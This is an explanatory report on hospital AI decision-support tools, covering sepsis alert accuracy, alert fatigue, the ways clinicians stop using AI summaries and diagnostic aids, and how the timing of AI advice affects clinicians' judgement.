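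Fatigue complicates this choice, because an alert helps only if somebody responds. Suppose tired clinicians respond properly to 60% of correct alerts at the low threshold, reaching 240 of the 400 patients correctly flagged. At the high threshold, which correctly flags 300, they would have to respond to 80% to reach the same number. The higher threshold therefore helps more patients only if it raises the response rate by more than a third. If clinicians already respond to more than 75% of correct alerts at the low threshold, even responding to every correct alert at the high threshold would reach fewer patients.

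The better model improves on both settings, but sepsis is uncommon enough that more than half of the model's alerts are still false. Some correct alerts will also be redundant because staff are already treating the patient for sepsis. If that were true of 250 of the 400 correctly flagged patients, only 150 of the 875 alerts, or 17%, would identify a patient whose sepsis was not already being treated. Improving the model's accuracy would not necessarily raise that share, since the easiest patients for a model to recognise may also be the easiest for a doctor.

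### Epic's sepsis model in 2021

The most widely discussed example is a sepsis prediction model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system.

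The researchers measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations yet missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Even if clinicians responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

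Staff must already have known about the sepsis behind many of the alerts. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports a later evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when the evaluation counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

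The number of alerts also depended on which patients were in the hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but those who remained were sicker, and alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure how many of the extra alerts were correct, but they point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when hospitals are short of staff.

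### The version hospitals use now

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They set the threshold at each system so that the model flagged 60% of septic patients.

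| | AUC | Patients who developed sepsis | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which at the same sensitivity flagged patients of whom only 7% to 14% had sepsis. It also provides information beyond what clinicians already suspect. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before anyone ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis), the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

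Even so, at least 74% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. Better accuracy also does not necessarily mean fewer false alarms for each correct one. The model separated septic patients from others better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a larger share of its flags were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The last column of the table is closer to what a ward would experience, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and one patient can cross the threshold many times. If a hospital turned every high score into an alert, staff would have to manage 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

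A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, shows how much a model's measured accuracy depends on how its predictions are counted. They ran the second version, without local tuning, in the background at three hospitals near Boston, so clinicians never saw its scores. When they counted each hospitalization once, 14.5% of flags were correct. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, about 4% were correct, or 24 false alerts for each correct one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. A vendor could truthfully quote the per-hospitalization figures to a hospital whose nurses would experience something closer to the hourly ones.

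Neither evaluation measured how clinicians responded. It remains unknown whether staff pay more attention to the second version than they did to the first.

### When clinicians do respond

Most research on warning systems measures only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, of which only three measured care or patient outcomes. In one, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care.

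Another study followed TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, through more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The comparison was not randomized, and clinicians may respond fastest to patients with a clear, treatable infection, who might have done better anyway.

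Mirugwe thinks TREWS succeeded largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it around their work, although he accepts that it also differed from Epic's model in its training data, its target and the support it received. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, reached a similar conclusion from 23 studies. Clinicians' adoption of a tool was more consistently associated with their involvement and the tool's fit with their workflow and record system than with the algorithm's performance alone.

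Monitoring patients more often can also make alert fatigue worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled real deterioration, and in some places deliberately turned them off.

### Higher thresholds

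Epic replied to the 2021 validation by arguing that a higher threshold with fewer false positives would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a model with fewer false positives can miss most septic patients. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes a sepsis model with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%. At the invented hospital, it would raise only 320 alerts, which would take 16 hours to review, but 59% of them would still be false and the model would miss 370 of the 500 septic patients.

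When a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, a lower override rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians respond better to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Removing the alerts could have caused this drop even if pharmacists read the rest no more carefully. If they accept seven of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they now accept seven of 50, and their override rate falls to 86%. To find out whether attention has improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

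Hospitals can also silence repeats for a few hours after each alert, which should help most if repetition is the problem. When Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell substantially but the share of correct ones stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence cut the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, block later alerts that would have been correct. If a patient triggers a false alert at eight in the morning and becomes septic at half past four, the system can't alert anyone again until four, only half an hour before. A hospital could avoid some of this by allowing a new alert during the silence if the score rises sharply, though that would bring back some of the false alarms.

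### Tiers and silent display

A tiered system interrupts clinicians only for the most urgent alerts and shows the others less intrusively. The expert chart review of drug warnings supports this approach, since clinicians overrode more warnings inappropriately when minor alerts appeared at the same time. With a risk score, though, tiers leave most of the threshold problem unsolved. The invented hospital could interrupt its doctors for the 775 patients above the high threshold and put the 1,050 between the two thresholds on a list. About one in ten patients on that list would have sepsis. If nobody reads the list, the hospital would miss the same 100 extra patients as it would using the high threshold alone.

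*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown three remedies to be feasible: tiered alerts, a required reason for overriding serious ones, and software that learns which alerts to suppress from each prescriber's past responses. Showing that a remedy is feasible doesn't establish that clinicians respond better to the alerts they still see. The learning software could also hide correct alerts because a tired doctor had stopped reading them, since her dismissals look the same in the data as well-judged ones.

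A silent display shows the score or a coloured flag where staff will see it when they look, without interrupting them. English hospital staff interviewed for *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* valued a visual prompt on the patient list, especially for patients far down it. They also found sepsis alerts less useful for more experienced staff and on units with more senior clinicians per patient. That would be a reason to interrupt a junior doctor on a general ward but show an intensive care consultant only the flag. But these are staff's opinions, and the interviews did not measure how quickly anyone reached a septic patient.

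Showing alerts silently on a list also makes fatigue harder to detect. Dismissing a pop-up leaves a record, but clinicians can ignore a flag on a list without dismissing it, so the hospital no longer has an override rate to help it notice that staff have stopped looking. To detect fatigue after moving its sepsis alerts to a list, a hospital would have to record how often clinicians open the list and how long flagged patients wait before somebody examines them.

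## How clinicians stop using a tool, and why

Disengagement is a lasting withdrawal of use or attention from a tool that is still available. A doctor who skips the list of flagged patients on one bad night has disengaged only if she never goes back to it. When the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020, its nurses did not disengage, because the hospital had removed the tool. Alert fatigue can lead to disengagement, but clinicians also abandon tools that never interrupt them.

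Clinicians can disengage from a tool in several ways. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI summary of each patient's chart and requires them to mark it as reviewed. A doctor can leave the summary unopened if it sits behind a button, or close it unread if it appears automatically. She can also work around the tool, for example by typing the same comment into the review box every time so that the system lets her continue. Or she can rubber-stamp the summary, which means approving an AI output without checking it.

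Rubber-stamping can easily look like enthusiasm because the doctor keeps using the tool and accepts nearly everything it produces. It is probably the most dangerous form of disengagement. An unopened summary can't mislead anyone, but a wrong one that a doctor has approved will look reliable to the next person who reads the chart.

Some low use is reasonable. A doctor who reads an alert, examines the patient and overrides it for a good reason has used the tool properly. A doctor who opens the summary for a patient with 12 years of records but ignores it for a healthy man with a sprained ankle has also used it properly. This selective use follows from the break-even rule. If doctors open a tool for only one patient in ten, it may be failing, or it may be useful only for those patients.

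### What a usage log can detect

Hospitals mostly learn about disengagement from usage logs, and some forms leave a much clearer trace than others.

| Behaviour | Trace in the log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Not opening the tool | No opening | Whether the patient's case called for it |
| Dismissing output unread | Closed within a second or two | Whether the clinician recognised a repeat |
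| Working around the tool | Often none, or one stock reason many times over | Whether the reason was true |
| Rubber-stamping | Quick approval without edits | Whether the clinician had checked elsewhere |
| Justified override | A rejection | Whether the rejection was right |
| Selective use | A low overall rate, uneven across patients | Whether the clinician picked the right patients |

Logs are much better at detecting that nobody opened a tool than at detecting that clinicians relied on it without checking. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, in which 22 volunteer clinicians were given an Epic tool that summarised earlier notes before each visit. Five of them said that they sometimes skipped the full notes because they had the summary. This was close to rubber-stamping,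 although nobody had to approve the summaries, and a log would have shown all five as engaged users. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not on anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots, and a clinician who read only the summary could not have known about the error.

Logs can also exaggerate how much clinicians have stopped using a tool. The NYU summaries appeared when clinicians opened the chart, so they could read them without clicking on anything.

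### SHAKED in an emergency department

SHAKED is a decision support system that combines several large language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments from an emergency patient's data. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), it runs at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, where the neurologist Shahar Shelly initiated and developed it.

Yusuf Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, summarises a *Nature Medicine* evaluation of SHAKED in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026). Yesil reports that the researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, even though expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers detected no adverse events. The odds of a doctor opening the software fell by 28% for each additional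 hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

When use is high, a given percentage fall in the odds of using a tool means a smaller percentage fall in the probability, but hourly falls compound over a shift. Suppose a doctor has a 70% chance of opening the tool at the start of her shift. If the odds fall by 28% every hour and nothing else changes, her chance is about 38% after four hours and 14% after eight. The two ends of the confidence interval for the hourly fall would give eight-hour chances of 5% and 34%.

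The decline within a shift and the decline over four weeks need separate explanations. Hours on shift start from zero each time a doctor comes to work, so they can't by themselves explain a fall in use from one week to the next. They could account for the whole fall from 68% to 30% only if doctors saw their typical patient nearly five hours later in the shift at the end of the study than at the beginning. If use recovers the next morning, the decline within a shift isn't disengagement, because it doesn't last. The fall over four weeks is more likely to be disengagement, though four weeks is a short time to judge whether a change lasts.

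The tool made little measurable difference to patients' time in the department. Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with specialists finished 9.4 minutes sooner in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077). The developers had claimed that the system cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes, Ynetnews reported in July 2026.

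Low use may explain part of the gap, because a comparison between units measures the effect of offering the tool, even to doctors who never open it. A 25-minute saving for half of the patients would average about 12 minutes across all of them. The comparison could also overstate or understate the tool's effect if the units treated different patients. A trial registration republished by Syfrah (2025) probably covers this evaluation, since it describes a study of AI decision support that Shelly leads in two wings of Rambam's emergency department. It lists the study as an observational cohort, so nobody assigned patients to a wing at random.

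### Chart summaries at UCLA

UCLA, which also ran the scribe trial, tested Epic's chart summaries in a stronger design. The trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes 284 outpatient clinicians, half of whom would be randomly assigned to use the tool for 90 days while the others worked as usual. The main outcome was task load. The researchers balanced the groups on task load and chart review time before the trial, but clinicians knew which group they were in.

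The results appeared as a preprint in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), the tool lowered task load by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale, a little less than the reductions UCLA had measured with ambient scribes. Burnout fell by 0.20 points and exhaustion by 0.24 on a four-point scale. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter.

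Use still fell by about half, with clinicians interacting with 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. This was partly because fewer clinicians used the tool at all. The share who did so in a given month fell by about a quarter, from 88.7% to 66.2%. The remaining users also opened a smaller share of their summaries, down about a third from roughly 24% to 16%, if those who stopped had received about as many summaries as everyone else.

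The fall in task load is surprising given how little clinicians used the tool. It produced 74,474 summaries, or about eight per clinician per working day, and the average clinician interacted with about one of those eight. Perhaps that one was for the patient with the longest chart, where a summary saves the most effort. Clinicians may also have read summaries without clicking on them, if UCLA displayed them as NYU did. Or knowing that they had the tool may have led clinicians to rate their task load lower, as may have happened in the scribe trial.

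Even if the relief was real, it did not keep the group using the tool. But the average may combine clinicians who felt relief and kept using the tool with others who felt none and stopped. The researchers could check this by comparing changes in task load between clinicians who were still opening summaries in the third month and those who had stopped.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

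Clinicians might stop using a tool because they are too busy to open it, it adds little to what they already know, they don't trust its accuracy, or the novelty has worn off. Each cause should produce a different pattern of use.

| Main cause | Expected pattern of use | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Lowest when staff are busy or tired, back up by the next shift | Less effort to open and check the output |
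| Little added value | Low for routine cases, steady where the tool helps | Output that changes what the clinician does next |
| Distrust of accuracy | Falls after a clinician meets an error, most of all where mistakes are dangerous | Fewer errors, or quicker ways to verify |
| Fading novelty | Highest at first, then a fall to a stable level | Probably nothing, since the later level reflects real demand |

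More than one can be true of the same hospital, and of the same doctor on different days.

### Workload

The workload explanation predicts the hours-on-shift result in SHAKED. Yesil goes further and says that fatigue "directly drove" the disengagement and that doctors drop non-essential software when emergency rooms fill up. But the result links use only to the time since a doctor started work, not to tiredness or the number of patients waiting. Late in a shift, a doctor may also take on fewer new patients because she has to finish with the ones she has. She would then have fewer diagnostic questions for the tool, even if she weren't tired. The researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing doctors at the same hour of their shifts on quiet and crowded days.

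Workload explains less of the drop in use in the UCLA trial. If heavy work had been the main obstacle, clinicians should have kept using a tool that made their work feel lighter. But a clinician has to spend time opening a summary while the next patient waits, and she may notice the relief only when she fills in a questionnaire weeks later. Near the end of the day, she may therefore skip a summary that would have helped her.

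Columbia University's medical centre in New York had a similar experience with AI-drafted replies to patients. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that clinicians replied 29.5% faster when they used a draft, but that response times across all messages rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced the tool. The researchers acknowledged that having to review each draft adds to cognitive burden, which may have put clinicians off using the drafts. Clinicians probably also used drafts for the easiest messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, so the 29.5% likely overstates the time a draft saves. A hospital that measured only the replies written with drafts would miss the overall rise in response times.

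### Little added value

A saving of 1.2 seconds per encounter comes to 24 seconds over a day of 20 patients. No clinician would notice that, and many would reasonably conclude that the summaries were not worth opening. The same explanation fits SHAKED's lack of effect on length of stay. It also fits the expert ratings, because reviewers who rate whether a suggestion is appropriate can't tell whether the doctor had thought of it before opening the tool.

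The best evidence for this explanation is that the odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high around radiology consultations (95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). Doctors who had given up on the tool altogether would have no reason to make an exception for radiology. Yesil interprets the pattern as selective use for complex decisions, where the mental benefit is greatest. That is plausible, but the odds ratio can't show why doctors used the tool more there. It may have been easier to reach at that point in their work.

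At NYU, the summaries helped some clinicians much more than others. Average chart-review time fell by 18 seconds per visit, from 3 minutes 22 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six clinicians who had spent more than 3.4 minutes on each chart saved 49 seconds, while 11 quicker readers saved one second. Some of this gap is probably regression to the mean, since people with unusually long times in one period tend to have more ordinary times in the next, and the pilot had no control group. If the difference is real, the quicker readers will probably stop opening summaries first. UCLA measured chart-review time before its trial began, so its data could test this prediction.

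Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 interview and observation studies of tools that make predictions from patient data. Clinicians often didn't know what to do with a risk expressed as a percentage. One emergency physician said most colleagues ignored the sepsis score because "it has not proved helpful to what we do next". Clinicians generally responded better to tools that recommended something specific, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test. One hospital replaced its percentages with three colour-like tiers of risk soon after launch, and clinicians there found the tiers easier to act on.

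### Distrust of accuracy

At UCLA, 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. Yesil Science argues that clinicians with these concerns have to double-check every summary and would rather read the chart themselves. The figure doesn't establish that distrust caused the decline in use, because it also includes complaints about limitations unrelated to errors. If distrust was the cause, clinicians who had found an error should have cut back sooner and more than those who had not.

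A few errors can put clinicians off a tool. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patients' charts with and without AI summaries. Even minor perceived inaccuracies led some to disregard the summaries entirely. All the physicians still said they were likely or very likely to use such a tool in practice, though stated intentions are poor evidence of later use.

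Distrust may also be justified, and it is then sensible for clinicians to stop spending time on the tool. When surgeons tried AI-written patient histories in the pilot reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, they had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries insufficiently thorough. The pilot did not clearly show a fall in cognitive load.

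This explanation is harder to apply to SHAKED, because experts found only one inappropriate output in 100. But doctors respond to how accurate a tool seems to them, and they don't see an expert panel's ratings during a shift. They may also expect more from a tool in an emergency department than elsewhere.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) supports that last possibility. The researchers surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would trust AI advice. That share fell to 47% for a deteriorating ward patient, and to 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically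 ill.

Besides accuracy, the clinicians' reasons included overreliance, too little training and doubts about the quality of the data behind the advice. When asked directly about overreliance, 79% agreed that it puts patients at risk. Also, 79% said that understanding an output increases their trust in it. In the interviews, 10 of 11 preferred opt-in alerts, where the recommended change takes effect only if the clinician chooses it, and seven preferred recommendations with links to the evidence.

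These answers describe expectations more than experience, because 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice and the interviews relied on mock alerts and an invented patient with septic shock. Each pair of mock alerts also differed in several ways at once, so the preference for opt-in designs may partly reflect their wording. Several of the researchers were involved in a trial of the kind of alert they showed. Still, the preference creates a dilemma for hospitals, because clinicians want tools they are free to ignore, and SHAKED's users, who had that freedom, ignored it increasingly often.

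### Fading novelty

People try a new tool out of curiosity, and some stop once they know what it does. This would lead to high use at first and then a fall to a stable level, regardless of workload or the accuracy of the output. SHAKED's four weeks and UCLA's three months both fit the high initial use and the fall, but neither was long enough to show whether use levelled off or kept falling towards zero.

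Clinicians seem to keep using some tools. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. Clinicians ask it questions about a patient, and it finds information, summarises notes or drafts text. In the five months after the hospital-wide launch, more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. Clinicians in a group of Kenyan clinics used their AI tool more over time.

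European users had far fewer conversations each with the assistant after its launch than during the pilot. In the one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations, about 17 each. After the launch, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three a month each. Pilots tend to attract the keenest staff, so the difference may not mean that anyone lost interest. But a hospital that planned on the pilot's rate would have overestimated use nearly sixfold.

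Novelty is hard to separate from little added value, because a clinician needs a few weeks to find out whether a tool helps her. If novelty alone explains the decline, use should fall about equally for every kind of patient, whereas if clinicians are learning where the tool helps, use should fall for routine patients but hold steady for those it helps with. The radiology exception in SHAKED suggests learning, although the evidence would be stronger if the gap between radiology and other uses widened over the four weeks. On the evidence so far, little added value is the simplest explanation of the decline over weeks in both studies. Workload is needed to explain the decline within a shift, and distrust probably contributed at UCLA.

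### How low use feeds on itself

A decline in use can also lead to further decline, because fewer staff know about the tool. In 2017 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced an Epic model that predicts which patients will be readmitted after discharge. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and a colour, with red for high risk. The hospital discharges more than 100 patients a day and can't give all of them extra follow-up, so the score was meant to direct help to those who needed it most. Use declined over the following years, and many staff no longer knew that the score existed.

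To find out why, Sperber, Haas and colleagues held three workshops with case managers, therapists and resident doctors, who drew diagrams of what had affected their use of the score. The researchers then turned the diagrams into a mathematical model (*Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, 2026).

In one of the model's feedback loops, the score's success eventually reduces its use. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, cuts payments to hospitals whose readmission rates are too high. The penalty makes managers care about the score, so they train staff to use it. If the score works, readmissions fall and the penalty shrinks, so managers lose interest and cut back on training. As trained staff leave, nobody teaches their replacements. One doctor pointed out that residents teach interns what they know, so a tool that today's residents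 have not heard of will be unknown four years later.

Another loop can run in either direction. Staff who use the score and see it help will use it more and recommend it to colleagues. Staff who rarely use it see few benefits and lose interest, which leaves even fewer benefits for anyone to see. The model calculates the share of discharges in which the score prevents a readmission roughly as follows:

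share prevented = share of staff trained × share of discharges where trained staff look at the score × share of discharges with a red alert × effectiveness of acting on it

Because the terms multiply, small declines in several of them can produce a large overall decline. A hypothetical hospital has 3,000 discharges a month, 15% of them with red alerts. Half of the staff are trained, those staff look at the score half of the time, and acting on it prevents a readmission for one in five red-alert patients. Using the score then prevents about 22 readmissions a month. If training and attention both drop to a quarter, it prevents about six.

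Staff might not notice even 22 avoided readmissions. Patients who are readmitted come back weeks after they leave, often to another team, and nobody can identify the patients whose readmissions were prevented. Staff see length of stay every day, and keeping a patient longer to prevent a readmission increases it. The model therefore includes the number of readmissions staff must avoid each month before they see the tool as a success.

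Sperber and colleagues ran the model under three sets of conditions. In the first, training was quick and the hospital had few competing priorities. Readmissions fell rapidly, and interest then faded as the rate approached Medicare's target. In the second, competing priorities such as a pandemic drew attention away, so interest faded sooner, fewer staff received training and readmissions fell less. In the third, the competing priorities remained, but the evidence that staff needed was lowered from 100 avoided readmissions a month to 3.5. Managers still lost interest once the hospital met its target, but the staff did not, and readmissions kept falling.

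These runs show that the workshop explanation is coherent, but they don't establish that it is what happened at Duke, because the researchers have not yet fitted the model to real data and they made generous assumptions, including that red alerts have no false positives. The researchers suggest that tools with more immediate feedback, such as alerts for deteriorating patients, may be less vulnerable. However, SHAKED gave its suggestions while the patient was still in the department, and its use fell by more than half in a month. An immediate suggestion helps to sustain use only if the doctor can also see that it improved something.

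The Duke workshops also revealed a more benign reason for falling use. Case managers said they had learned from the red alert to question certain patients in more depth, and over time they came to recognise those patients without it. One said, "now we know what we're looking for". The hospital had therefore kept some of the tool's benefit even as logged use fell. New case managers have not had that experience with the alert, though, and nobody at Duke appears to have tested whether the experienced ones identify the same patients as the score would.

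### Advice that clinicians read and reject

Advice may help even when a clinician does not follow it. Suppose a sepsis score is high, but the night doctor thinks her patient's fast pulse comes from pain. She overrides the alert, and the log records only that. Yet the score worries her enough that she also orders a lactate test and asks a colleague to look at the patient.

In their review, Parsons and colleagues found that clinicians who disregarded a prediction often went on to reassess their own judgement, for example by ordering further tests or consulting colleagues. They challenge the assumption that a prediction adds little when clinicians don't follow it, which is another reason not to judge a tool by its override rate.

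This evidence comes largely from what clinicians said about their own reasoning, and only eight of the tools in the review were in clinical use. The review also excluded tools that mainly analyze images or text, so its findings may not apply to SHAKED or to chart summaries. Rethinking a decision can lead to an extra test, which costs money and may mean drawing more blood, or a second opinion, which takes a colleague away from other work. If the alert was false, as most sepsis alerts are, the doctor's first decision may have been right.

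A clinician also has to read the advice before it can make her rethink anything. An alert can change her mind about something even if she rejects it, but not if she closes it within a second. To find out whether overridden alerts do any good, a hospital could first use its logs to separate the alerts that doctors considered from those they closed at once. It could then check whether doctors who spent time on an alert ordered more tests in the next hour than doctors who had similar patients and no alert. It would still need to find out whether those tests caught anything.

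## When the AI's advice reaches the clinician

Advice can make a clinician rethink a decision only if it arrives while she can still change it. But if it arrives before she has formed her own view, she may simply accept it. The timing of the advice can therefore change what a review step achieves, even with the same model and staff.

### Four arrangements for one patient

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient at a Kenyan clinic who had been vomiting. The clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but had not recorded the patient's anaemia, which a blood test had shown (haemoglobin of 9.9 grams per decilitre and unusually small red cells). Suppose this patient visits four clinics that use the same model in different ways.

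In an *AI-first* clinic, the model lists tonsillitis and anaemia as soon as the blood results arrive, and the clinician reads the list before making a diagnosis. She will probably notice the anaemia, but she may not look for conditions that aren't on the list.

In a clinic where the clinician and the model *work together*, she types that she suspects tonsillitis, and the model flags the small red cells. She asks what could cause them and settles on a diagnosis after several exchanges. This arrangement probably takes the most time.

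In a *clinician-first* clinic, the clinician records a diagnosis, such as tonsillitis, and chooses a treatment, then reads the model's advice and compares it with her own decisions. She has to read the advice for every patient, including the many for whom it matches what she decided.

With a *background check*, the software compares the clinician's diagnosis with the blood results and interrupts her if, for example, the diagnosis leaves out anaemia shown in the results. If the next patient's notes are in order, she has nothing to read. But when no alert appears, she can't tell whether the notes are correct or the model has missed a problem.

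The Kenyan clinic used a background check. After the alert, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

### Advice on request and automatic advice

A hospital also has to decide whether clinicians receive the advice automatically or only when they ask for it. Either option can be used with any of the four timing arrangements.

| | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | She asks for possible diagnoses before making her own | A list appears with the blood results |
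| Working together | She starts a conversation when she wants one | The software comments as she types |
| Clinician first | She presses a button after recording her diagnosis | An opinion appears once she has recorded it |
| Background check | She submits a finished note for checking | The software checks every note and reports only problems |

Advice given only on request lets clinicians save their attention for difficult cases. But a clinician who doesn't realize she is wrong has no reason to ask for it. Clinicians may also use the tool less over time, as happened with SHAKED, the emergency department tool that doctors had to open themselves. Automatic advice reaches overconfident clinicians too, but it causes more interruptions.

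### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first opinion to pull later judgements towards it. A clinician who reads "tonsillitis" before examining a patient may pay more attention to the throat and give less weight to signs of something else.

Seeing a wrong AI opinion first can make clinicians much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating of how suspicious the image was. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The experiment did not test whether wrong advice would have had less influence if the radiologists had recorded their own ratings first.

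Having the clinician make a diagnosis before she sees the AI's advice doesn't remove anchoring, because she can anchor on her own diagnosis. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with an anaemia like the one in Kenya, the clinician alone would miss it in 300 and the model alone in 200. If their errors are independent, both would miss it in 60.

Suppose that when the AI goes first, she accepts the diagnosis of anaemia whenever the model lists it. Of the 200 patients for whom the model omits it, she would have spotted 140 unaided. If reading an incomplete list halves that number to 70, the clinic misses 130 patients. When the clinician goes first, the model points out the anaemia in 240 of the 300 patients she overlooked. If she keeps her original diagnosis in a quarter of those 240, the clinic misses those 60 patients and the 60 the model also missed, or 120 in total. Small changes in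 either assumption would reverse the ranking, so only an experiment can settle which order is better.

### An experiment on who goes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested two orders in which physicians and AI can work together. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the diagnoses and next steps suggested by a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the system could also produce a table that compared the physician's opinion with its own and criticised each diagnosis, and physicians could discuss the case with it.

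Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI's advice came second and 85% when it came first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

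Anchoring could have produced this apparent advantage for AI first. The model alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the average used, so physicians who shifted their answers towards the model's would usually have improved. With a weaker model, or with cases chosen because the model got them wrong, the same shift would have lowered the scores. The groups also differed in how the comparison table was shown. It was optional in the AI-first group, while in the AI-second group it was meant to appear automatically but failed to in 10% of cases.

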